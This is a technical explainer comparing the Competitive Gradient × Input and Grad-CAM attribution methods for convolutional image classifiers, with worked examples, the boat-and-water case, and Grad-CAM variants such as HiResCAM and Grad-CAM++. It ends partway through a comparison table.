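# Competitive Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM: how they differ and where each is reliable

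## What an attribution map claims, and what would make it reliable

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "boat" or "horse". An attribution map is an array of scores, one per pixel or region of the photograph, that is meant to show how much each contributed to the score of one chosen class. Software usually displays the array as a heat map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colouring, with red for parts that raised the class score and blue for parts that lowered it. People want these maps because a classifier's output does not include reasons, and high accuracy on test photographs does not show whether the answers depend on the object or on incidental details of how people photograph it.

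Competitive Gradient × Input (CGI) and Grad-CAM both compute attribution maps. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed CGI in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, and Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the other method in *Grad-CAM*. Both use gradients and apply to convolutional networks, but they assign scores to different stages of the network's computation.

### From pixels to a class score

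Experiments on both methods have used the VGG networks, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. In the example here, the version with sixteen weight layers is given a photograph of a boat.

The input photograph is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel, so an input value of zero represents that average rather than black.

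The first convolutional layer slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is a 3 × 3 window of learned weights for each colour channel. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the window by the weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative sum with zero. Each filter produces a grid of results called a feature map. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps.

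Pooling layers between groups of convolutional layers keep only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height. Four of them reduce the side of the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and finally 14. The number of feature maps grows along the way, and the last convolutional layer produces 512 of them, each with 14 × 14 cells. Each cell lines up with a square of 16 × 16 pixels in the photograph but depends on a much larger patch. Two 3 × 3 windows in a row cover 5 × 5 pixels, three cover 7 × 7, and all thirteen convolutional layers and four pooling layers together cover 196 × 196 (less at the borders, where the patch runs off the photograph). A high value in one cell is therefore only rough evidence of where in the photograph its cause lies.

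A fifth pooling layer reduces the maps to 7 × 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes in all the values of the layer before. The last of them has 1,000 units, one per class, and its outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With S(c) for the logit of class c, the probability is

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + … + exp(S(1000))].

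CGI and Grad-CAM both normally explain a class's logit rather than its softmax probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. If a network has only three classes, with logits of 5 for "boat", 3 for "aeroplane" and 1 for "horse", softmax gives "boat" a probability of 0.87. If the logit for "aeroplane" then falls from 3 to 1 and the other two stay the same, the probability of "boat" rises to 0.96, although there is no further evidence of a boat. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the logit for this reason when they generated images to maximise a class's score, because an optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the logits of the other classes.

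### A large gradient is not a large contribution

The gradient of a logit is the list of its rates of change, one for each input value. If the rate for one value is 0.3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. A single backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 rates for a class. Simonyan and colleagues turned the magnitudes of these rates directly into a map. Near the given photograph, the network is approximately a linear function whose weights are these rates, so a small change to a pixel with a large rate changes the logit a lot.

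The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the present score, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues use a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where the gradients are 1.05 and 10. If an investor puts 60,000 into the first and 2,000 into the second, the first contributes 63,000 to the final capital and the second only 20,000, even though the second has nearly ten times the gradient. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest more money, while multiplying it by the amount invested gives each investment's contribution to the final capital.

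Gradient times input can also fail because networks are not linear. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which uses a single ReLU, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero too. Yet the input accounts for the entire output, since setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

The last example compares the actual input with an input of zero. Any claim about contributions needs such a point of comparison, usually called the baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows how much depends on the baseline, using a simulated variable that averages 2 and enters the outcome with a coefficient of 1. The variable contributes 2 on average when measured against zero, but nothing on average when measured against its own mean. Both results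 are correct because they answer different questions. In a VGG network, a baseline of zero is a picture of uniform average colour, so a pixel of exactly that colour gets no credit by definition, even in the middle of the hull.

### What the two methods return

CGI returns a score for every input value, and the score is zero wherever another class has a more extreme score for that value. Grad-CAM returns a coarse map of regions. In VGG, this map is a 14 × 14 grid with no negative scores. Software then stretches the map to the size of the photograph.

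One Grad-CAM cell corresponds to 768 separate CGI scores. The methods also explain different amounts of the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that Grad-CAM in its usual form treats all the convolutional layers as preprocessing and explains only the layers after them. They consider this much easier than explaining the whole network from the pixels up, as CGI attempts to do.

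### Faithful, well placed, or convincing

People praise attribution maps for three properties that are easy to confuse. A map is faithful if it reflects what the network used, whether or not a person would expect it. Localisation is how much of the positive score falls inside the region that contains the evidence for the class. The literature calls a map plausible if it looks right to a person.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility for systems that process language, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It produces convincing reasons, but there is no guarantee that they match how the system it is supposed to explain actually works. An equivalent for images would be a separate program that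 finds boats and paints a warm glow over each one, with its output presented as the attribution map of another classifier. The map would look right and score well against a box drawn around the boat, even though it has no connection to the classifier.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model learned, and they concede that a completely faithful explanation would be a full description of the model, which nobody could read. Any heat map leaves out most of the computation, but one can hope to test whether what it does show is accurate.

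### The boat and the water

A real case shows that the three properties do not always occur together. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC photographs, a standard collection with twenty classes. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of local image patches and feeds them to a linear model. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. The researchers then computed attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards and divides it among the inputs. Most of the positive score lay on the boat for the network and on the water for the Fisher vector classifier.

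*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined this case further. In the maps of the Fisher vector model, sails that rose in front of the horizon got negative scores because they blocked the view of the water. Given a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the model scored strongly against "boat" and classified it as "aeroplane", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. The Fisher vector model's error supports its maps independently, because a model that relies on water to recognise boats should fail when there is no water.

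About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag in a lower corner, and the same model's maps put most of the score on the tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse.

None of these maps came from CGI or Grad-CAM, and the model that relied on water was not a convolutional network. But convolutional networks can rely on such cues too. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their convolutional network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the image borders, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. So we can reasonably imagine a convolutional network that recognises boats by the water, and ask how a faithful map of it would fare.

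The map marks the water. Suppose a person draws a box around the boat, the box covers 20% of the photograph, and 10% of the map's positive score falls inside it. A common measure of localisation is that share, here 0.10. A blank map with the same positive score everywhere would get 0.20, so the faithful map scores lower than one with no information in it. The map places the evidence correctly, but the person who drew the box wrongly assumed that this network's evidence for "boat" lies on the boat. Rao and colleagues make the same objection to boxes in general, since networks are known to use an object's surroundings.

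Bach and colleagues used such a comparison to judge the classifier rather than the map. They divided the average score per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. In the example above, the result is (0.9/0.8) / (0.1/0.2) = 2.25, a high value that they would read as a sign that the classifier depends on context. They trusted the map after checking separately that disturbing the regions their scores picked out lowered the prediction. The ratio cannot test the classifier and the map at once, so using it to judge the map requires trusting the classifier.

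### Four kinds of test

Nobody knows the true attributions for an ordinary photograph, so a map can't be checked against them. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers can't directly observe a language model's reasoning either, so they judge faithfulness by proxies, each with its own assumptions. The proxies for CGI and Grad-CAM fall into four groups, which differ mainly in what counts as the right answer.

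In the first group of tests, the experimenter changes the model. Gupta and Arora describe two versions, one that replaces the learned weights with random ones and one that retrains the network on shuffled labels. A map passes if it changes. If a boat classifier's map still traces the waterline after its weights are randomized, that pattern cannot come from anything the classifier learned. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map that changes from one wrong pattern to another also passes.

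Other researchers build images in which the relevant region is known. For example, they put four photographs of different classes in a grid, and the map for "boat" should mark the cell with the boat photograph. Rao and colleagues note that parts of the other photographs may still supply evidence for the class, and they also built a stricter version that cuts the connections through which the other cells could influence the score. The map that marks the water does well in both versions, because the water is in the same cell as the boat.

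Deletion tests evaluate a map using the network's own response. The experimenter removes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, and the better the map, the faster the class score should fall. Covering the water lowers the imagined network's "boat" logit, which counts in favour of the map. But removing pixels means replacing them with something else. A flat grey patch over the sea keeps the sea's shape and position, and either may influence the network.

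The last kind of test compares maps with boxes or outlines that people draw around the object, and treats the marked area as the right answer. In one version, the pointing game, a map passes if its highest-valued point falls on the object. The water map fails here, and the painted glow from the unrelated boat-finder passes. Yet the classifier's owner could learn only from the water map that the classifier may miss a boat in dry dock.

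## Gradient × Input and the competition among classes

CGI builds on an older attribution method, Gradient × Input, which gives the input value xⱼ this score for class c:

Rⱼ(c) = xⱼ · ∂S(c)/∂xⱼ

Gradient × Input multiplies each input feature xⱼ by the logit's partial derivative with respect to xⱼ. The product estimates how far the logit would fall if xⱼ were set to zero and the derivative stayed constant along the way.

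In a linear model, such as the formula for the two investments, the rate stays the same, so the estimate is exact. If the logit is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the score of xⱼ is wⱼxⱼ, and setting any group of inputs to zero lowers the logit by the total of their scores. The bias b is a constant, so it isn't included in any input's score.

Ancona and colleagues proved that Gradient × Input has this property for every group of inputs only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were. In other models, interactions between inputs prevent it. Suppose a network recognises a boat only when the image contains both a hull and a sail, and the logit falls by 5 if either or both are removed. The hull and the sail would each need a score of 5, but their scores would also have to add up to 5. No method that gives each input a single number can meet all three conditions.

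### Where the method came from

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied gradients by inputs and found that this substantially improved the maps of small photographs. The maps looked sharper, although Ancona and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photographs themselves.

Shrikumar and colleagues used Gradient × Input mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the actual input with its activation on a reference input, then divides the difference in the output among the input features. In one test, they trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they displayed, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while Gradient × Input missed GATA.

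Biases are one reason the two methods disagree. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the Gradient × Input score are both zero. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the score jumps to 10.1. The score exceeds the output by 10 because it omits the bias. For the same input, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives x a score of 0.1.

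### Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the maps of boats and water, looks quite different. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined it as assigning each unit a relevance, with the output's relevance equal to the class score, under the constraint that total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next. Many rules satisfy this constraint. The basic one divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation.

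A small network shows the rule at work. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 4 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

The logit is h₁ − h₂ = 4 − 3 = 1, so h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and h₂ receives −3. Each input supplied half of h₁, so x₁ and x₂ each receive 2 from it. For h₂, x₁ supplied 1 and x₂ supplied 2, so they receive −1 and −2. The totals are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Gradient × Input gives the same result in fewer steps. The logit's derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 1 and 0.

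This agreement holds in general because the rule divides by a unit's activation at every step, and the unit's relevance contains that same activation as a factor. The two cancel, leaving only the weights that make up the gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). Both proofs cover networks with ReLU and max pooling, and both include the bias in each unit's input.

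Software usually adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero. Ancona and colleagues showed that this version, ε-LRP, still matches Gradient × Input in ReLU networks as long as ε is negligible. DeepLIFT, in the form they studied, also matches if the reference is zero and the network has no biases. The VGG networks have biases, so DeepLIFT can give different scores there.

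### One digit in every map

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, whatever its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues examined this effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black background pixels stored as zero. For a handwritten 4, the plain gradient highlighted the gap between the two uprights at the top, where extra ink would turn the digit into a 9, but almost all of the Gradient × Input score was on the strokes. When the researchers added noise to the images, so that the background was no longer zero, the clean outline of the digit deteriorated.

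Gupta and Arora trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and computed Gradient × Input maps of a handwritten 3 for different digit classes. The 3 was clearly visible in every map. The maps differed in places, and those for "5" and "7" had positive scores where one would expect those digits to have ink and negative scores where one would not. But many pixels, including some that a person would consider irrelevant, had positive scores for more than one class. Gupta and Arora saw similar overlaps on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with the thousand classes that VGG distinguishes.

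The input xⱼ is a factor in the score of every class, and only the gradient differs. The map for "7" therefore shows the same strokes as the map for "3", so a map for "3" that shows a 3 is weak evidence that the network used those strokes to recognise a 3. Gupta and Arora address this by computing the maps for all classes and removing from the chosen map every score that is more extreme for another class.

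They liken a pixel's score to a vote. Suppose the network predicts class A, and a pixel scores positively for A but higher for B. B's logit is lower than A's, so the pixel makes up an even larger share of B's total, and they conclude that it may have little relevance to A. This reasoning requires scores that are comparable across classes, so they start from a method whose scores add up, at least approximately, to the logit.

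### The CGI algorithm

To explain class y, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Run the image through the network to obtain the logits.
2. For every class c, run one backward pass from its logit and multiply the resulting gradient by the input. This gives a score Rⱼ(c) for each input value and each class.
3. Where the chosen class has a positive score, keep it if no other class has a higher score for that input value.
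4. Where the chosen class has a negative score, keep it if no other class has a lower one.
5. Set all other scores to zero.

The rules for positive and negative scores differ because a positive score counts for a class and a negative score counts against it. A value that counts strongly against class A belongs in the map of A only if it counts against A more than against any other class.

As an example, take an image with three pixels, (1, 2, 1), and a linear classifier with three classes and no biases.

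| Class | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Logit | CGI map | Sum of CGI map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, −1) | (3, 2, −1) | 4 | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| B | (1, 1.5, −2) | (1, 3, −2) | 2 | (0, 3, −2) | 1 |
| C | (−1, 0.5, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 |

The network predicts A. The first pixel scores 3 for A, more than for B or C, so CGI keeps it. The second pixel scores 2 for A but 3 for B, so CGI sets it to zero. The third scores −1 for A and −2 for B, so it counts more heavily against B, and CGI sets it to zero too. The result is (3, 0, 0), which sums to 3, while the logit for A is 4. The Gradient × Input scores sum to the whole logit in this example, but CGI does not preserve this property.

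The second pixel is also zero in A's map, although it supplies half of A's logit and contributes twice as much to A as to C. A zero in a CGI map can therefore mean that the pixel supported the class but supported another class more, rather than that the network ignored it.

For each input value, a class keeps either its full score or none of it. If the first pixel's score for B rose from 1 to 2.9, A would still keep its full 3, but if it rose to 3.1, A would keep nothing. When two classes tie for the most extreme score, Gupta and Arora's pseudocode lets both keep it, although their written description requires a score more extreme than every other class's. Apart from ties, at most two classes can keep a score for the same input value: the one with the highest positive score and the one with the lowest negative score.

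For a colour photograph, the algorithm compares the classes separately for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A pixel in the sea might keep its blue score for "boat" but lose its red and green scores. All the classes share the same xⱼ in each comparison, so only the gradients and the sign of xⱼ determine which class has the most extreme score. The size of xⱼ only scales the score that the map displays.

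The sign of a score determines which rule applies to it, and gradient methods often get the sign wrong in large networks. Ancona and colleagues compared scores with the change in the logit when they set inputs to zero. On Inception V3, a deep ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly. CGI inherits these errors from Gradient × Input, and competition cannot correct them.

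Gupta and Arora call CGI efficient because it needs no extra training and uses only the input and its gradients. It does need one gradient per class, whereas Gradient × Input needs one in total. That means ten backward passes for MNIST and a thousand for VGG, where they produce about 150 million scores per photograph. A program can avoid storing all these scores by keeping a running maximum and minimum for each input value. The same thousand passes are enough to build the CGI map of any class.

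### Why competition might spare a trained network

Gupta and Arora designed CGI to pass tests that randomise a network's weights, so competition should erase most of the map when the weights are random and much less of it when the network is trained.

If the gradients of k classes are random and interchangeable, each class has the highest score for a given input value with probability 1/k. Gupta and Arora conclude that the chosen class loses the value with probability 1 − 1/k. Their count leaves out the rule for negative scores, and that rule gives the class another chance to keep the value. If the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the class keeps close to 2/k of the values, or about 20% with ten classes and 0.2% with a thousand.

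The same counting would also erase a trained network's map unless its gradients differed from random ones in some way. Gupta and Arora prove that in a ReLU network without biases the Gradient × Input scores add up exactly to the logit, and they observe a roughly linear relation between the two in VGG-19, which has biases. A high logit thus implies that the gradient and the input are correlated. They report that in accurately trained networks the chosen class has a logit two or four times as high as the others, so its gradient should also be more strongly correlated with the input.

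They then build a simplified model with one competing class. The input and the chosen class's gradient are random vectors of n numbers whose inner product is at least δ, which stands for the logit. On real data they found δ between 0.1 and 0.2 for the chosen class. Two unrelated vectors with n = 10,000 would have an inner product of about 0.01, so the correlation is ten to twenty times what would be expected by chance.

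In the model, the two classes' gradients are correlated on half of the input values, which are features that both classes use, and independent on the other half. With δ = 0.2, the shared half contributes about 0.1 to the chosen class's logit and 0.05 to the other's. The independent half adds another 0.1 to the chosen class's logit and roughly nothing to the other's, so the other class's logit is about a quarter of the chosen class's. Gupta and Arora derive the figures for the shared half from a standard argument about random vectors in high dimensions, but they don't write the argument out.

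The next step is to apply competition and see how much of the chosen class's score remains. An exact answer would require a multidimensional integral, so the paper uses simulations, averaging 100 samples. A significant contribution remains from both halves, so in this model competition reduces the map but does not erase it.

However, the simulation has only one competing class, while an ImageNet network has 999. A correlation of 0.2 over the whole image is a very slight advantage at any single input value. If the simulation had 999 competing classes with independent random gradients, a rough calculation suggests that the chosen class would keep about one value in 400, compared with one in 500 for a random network, so both maps would be almost blank.

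Gupta and Arora acknowledge that their model ignores the unevenness of real gradients, in which each class concentrates its score on a subset of the pixels. If two classes each concentrate on 20% of the pixels, and the two subsets are independent, they overlap on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the image. Gupta and Arora present this as a heuristic, and it too considers only two classes. That 4% is a fifth of the chosen class's pixels, and with 999 other classes, each of the chosen class's pixels would be important to about 200 of them. The subsets are also unlikely to be independent, since the MNIST maps that motivated the method overlapped so much.

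The theory therefore makes it plausible that a map survives competition with one other class, but doesn't explain how a map survives in a thousand-class network. For that case, Gupta and Arora rely on examples, showing CGI maps from VGG-19 beside Gradient × Input maps of the same photographs and judging them to be of comparable quality. If that judgement is right, the gradients of a trained network must have more structure than they have in the theoretical model.

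### Competition applied to LRP

Gupta and Arora argue that the same competition can improve any method whose scores add up to the logit, and they tried it on LRP. Competitive LRP propagates relevance backwards once from each class's logit. It keeps a positive relevance for the chosen class if no other class has a higher one, keeps a negative relevance if no other class has a lower one, and sets the rest to zero. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) likewise argued that LRP can assign relevance to the wrong regions because it considers only the target class.

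Gupta and Arora computed their LRP scores for VGG-16 with iNNvestigate, a library of attribution methods, but do not say which propagation rule they used. If they used ε-LRP with a negligible ε, the scores would equal those of Gradient × Input, because VGG-16 is a ReLU network, and competitive LRP would be identical to CGI. Other rules distribute the relevance differently and can change which class has the most extreme score at a pixel. It is therefore hard to tell how far the LRP experiment is independent evidence for competition. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises researchers to justify the rule they use for each layer.

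## Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM and its variants

CGI follows the gradient back to the pixels, while Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer, where each feature map responds to some visual pattern, such as a wheel or a face. The idea of drawing a map from that layer comes from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015).

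### CAM and the network it needs

CAM works only for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its cells, and a single linear layer turns these averages into logits. Write Aₖ(i) for the value of feature map k at cell i, Z for the number of cells, and wₖ(c) for the weight that connects feature map k to class c. Leaving out the bias, the logit is

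S(c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · (1/Z) Σᵢ Aₖ(i).

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so we can add over the feature maps first and average over the cells afterwards. The sum at each cell is the class activation map:

M(i) = Σₖ wₖ(c) · Aₖ(i)

Suppose there are two cells and two feature maps. The first map is (3, 1) and has a weight of 2 for "boat", and the second is (0, 2) and has a weight of −1. The class activation map is (6, 0), and its average, 3, is the logit. The second cell gets zero because its evidence for and against a boat cancels out.

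The weights differ between classes, so the maps do too. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" marked the round upper part and the map for "palace" marked the flat lower part.

VGG does not end this way. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, an averaging step and a linear layer, then trained the network further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The share of photographs whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. VGG's two-point loss may be tolerable, but the map now explains the altered network, not why the original VGG classified an image as "boat". ResNets and DenseNets already have the required ending and need no alteration.

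### Grad-CAM in six steps

Selvaraju and colleagues replaced CAM's weights with averaged gradients, which any network with convolutional layers and a differentiable output can supply. For "boat" in VGG, the computation goes as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Run one backward pass from the "boat" logit down to that layer. It gives a derivative for each of the 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 activations. Write gₖ(i) for ∂S(c)/∂Aₖ(i).
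3. Average the derivatives of each feature map over its cells, which leaves 512 weights: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ gₖ(i).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results at each cell.
5. Set negative sums to zero. The map is now L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i)).
6. Stretch the map to 224 × 224 by interpolating between neighbouring cells. Software usually also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

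The weight αₖ is proportional to how fast the logit would rise if every cell of feature map k rose by the same small amount. In a network with the final layers CAM requires, every derivative in feature map k equals wₖ(c)/Z, so Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM, apart from a constant scale factor and the ReLU.

Grad-CAM takes one partial backward pass, while CGI takes a full one for every class. Grad-CAM also has no competition between classes, so a feature map that responds to open water can get a large weight for "boat" even if it supports "seashore" more.

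Grad-CAM implementations do not all follow these steps, so two maps labelled Grad-CAM can come from different formulas. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some implementations start from the softmax probability instead of the logit, so the gradient also depends on the other classes. They also found some that set negative derivatives to zero before averaging.

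### What the grid can and cannot show

For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the last feature maps are 14 × 14 in VGG and 7 × 7 in GoogLeNet and the usual ResNets, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. A map this coarse can show roughly where a small boat is, but it cannot trace the boat's outline or separate the mast from the hull if both fall in the same cell. The smooth edges in a published heat map come from interpolating the map to the size of the photograph, which adds no information.

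Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this limit when they used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The maps missed bicycles, which they attributed to the bicycles' thin frames and the coarse 14 × 14 grid. In another failure, the maps marked two people's faces but left out their clothes. A finer grid might not have helped there, since the network may have relied most on the faces.

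A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that finer feature maps improve localisation. They removed layers from GoogLeNet, which enlarged its last feature maps from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14, and drew boxes around the regions each network highlighted. The share of photographs with a wrong class or a badly placed box fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, even though the altered network classified slightly worse. They attribute the original network's poorer boxes to the lower resolution of its feature maps, but the two networks also differed in their layers and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

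The choice of layer alone determines the number of cells in a Grad-CAM map. A method that skips Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients gets the same 14 × 14 grid from the same layer. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) attributes the coarseness to this averaging and adds that the maps miss small or low-contrast features. The averaging can make small features fade, but it doesn't reduce the number of cells.

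### Averaging can mark the wrong place

Averaging the derivatives can also make Grad-CAM highlight evidence against the class. For example, a single feature map might have two cells with activations (4, 1) and logit derivatives (−1, 3). The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM returns (4, 1) and marks the first cell most strongly. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative gives (−4, 3). If the rest of the network is linear, setting the first cell to zero would raise the logit by 4, so that cell is evidence against the class, while setting the second to zero would lower the logit by 3.

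Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, raised this objection in general form. Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, so the feature map's contribution always has the same pattern as the feature map itself, or the inverted pattern if the number is negative. The derivatives may call for a change of sign in one corner only, and the average erases that. Their own method, HiResCAM, multiplies before it sums:

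H(i) = Σₖ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i)

HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) computes gradient × activation, the counterpart of Gradient × Input at an inner layer. Software then applies the same ReLU and rescaling as for Grad-CAM. Despite the name, the map's grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

Draelos and Carin prove that the products gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i) mark only relevant places in networks where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the logit is a weighted sum of all the activations, plus a bias, and each derivative is the weight of its activation. The products are therefore exactly the terms that the network adds to the bias to get the logit. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with their average over the cells, which changes them unless they were already equal. The proof does not cover VGG, which has three fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin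 say that neither method provably marks only relevant places in such networks.

To see how far HiResCAM and Grad-CAM differ in practice, they trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. On PASCAL VOC photographs, they measured the distance between each map and the locations the model used. HiResCAM scored zero for every class, while Grad-CAM's mean distances ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM was bound to score zero, because the reference consisted of the same products that it computes. The experiment does show that averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, changes the map in trained networks, by very different amounts for different classes.

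They also showed people the two maps side by side for 250 photograph-class pairs and asked which highlighted region was bigger, collecting five answers to each question. People chose Grad-CAM's region more often than HiResCAM's for 16 of the 20 classes. The gap was widest for dogs, at 71% against 14%, but it reversed for potted plants, at 22% against 68%. So Grad-CAM's averaging usually enlarges the highlighted region, though it can also shrink it. In two examples from chest scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a model that had relied on the correct organ.

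### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Many researchers have kept Grad-CAM's weighted sum and looked for better weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, concludes that no weighting rule guarantees faithfulness, fine resolution, low compute and compatibility with any model at once.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed the best-known alternative in *Grad-CAM++* (2017). They were concerned with photographs that contain several objects of one class. In their example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to a different instance of the object, which covers 15, 4 and 2 cells. The derivative is 1 wherever a feature map is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller instances almost vanish from the map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive derivatives and gives each its own coefficient:

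wₖ = Σᵢ aₖ(i) · ReLU(gₖ(i))

In the form that most implementations use, according to Lerma and Lucas, the coefficient is

aₖ(i) = 1 / (2 + gₖ(i) · Σⱼ Aₖ(j)),

or zero where the derivative is zero. If the active cells in the example have an activation of 1, this formula gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The three instances are now almost equally bright.

Lerma and Lucas found that real networks behave differently. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the term added to 2 in the denominator was usually tiny. Most coefficients for one photograph lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and a run over 10,000 photographs confirmed that they cluster around one half. A constant coefficient cancels out when software rescales the map, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero. In the example, the weights would again be in the ratio 15 to 4 to 2, and the correction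 for small instances would be lost. The few exceptions don't restore it, because the coefficient becomes extremely large when the denominator is close to zero. In one case it reached about −1.4 million.

Lerma and Lucas also criticise the derivation. It uses one equation per class to determine a coefficient for every cell, but such an equation has infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving ax = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that a = 2x.

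Grad-CAM++ often does better than Grad-CAM in published tests, and using only positive derivatives appears to account for most of the improvement. Lerma and Lucas darkened each photograph wherever a map had low values, then ran the network on the result. On 4,219 photographs, the probability of the correct class was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with standard Grad-CAM. With Grad-CAM restricted to positive derivatives, it was 1.16 times as high as with the standard version.

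XGrad-CAM averages the derivatives too, but lets cells with high activations count for more:

wₖ = Σᵢ gₖ(i) · Aₖ(i) / Σᵢ Aₖ(i)

*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) explains that the variant differs from Grad-CAM because its weight includes products of activation and derivative. With this weight, the feature map's contributions have the same total as in HiResCAM. They still follow the feature map's pattern, because the same weight multiplies every cell.

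Layer-CAM, by contrast, uses local derivatives as HiResCAM does, but sets the negative ones to zero:

L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(gₖ(i)) · Aₖ(i))

For the feature map with activations (4, 1) and derivatives (−1, 3), the methods give these results before the final ReLU:

| Method | Multiplier | Contribution of the feature map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 for both cells | (4, 1) |
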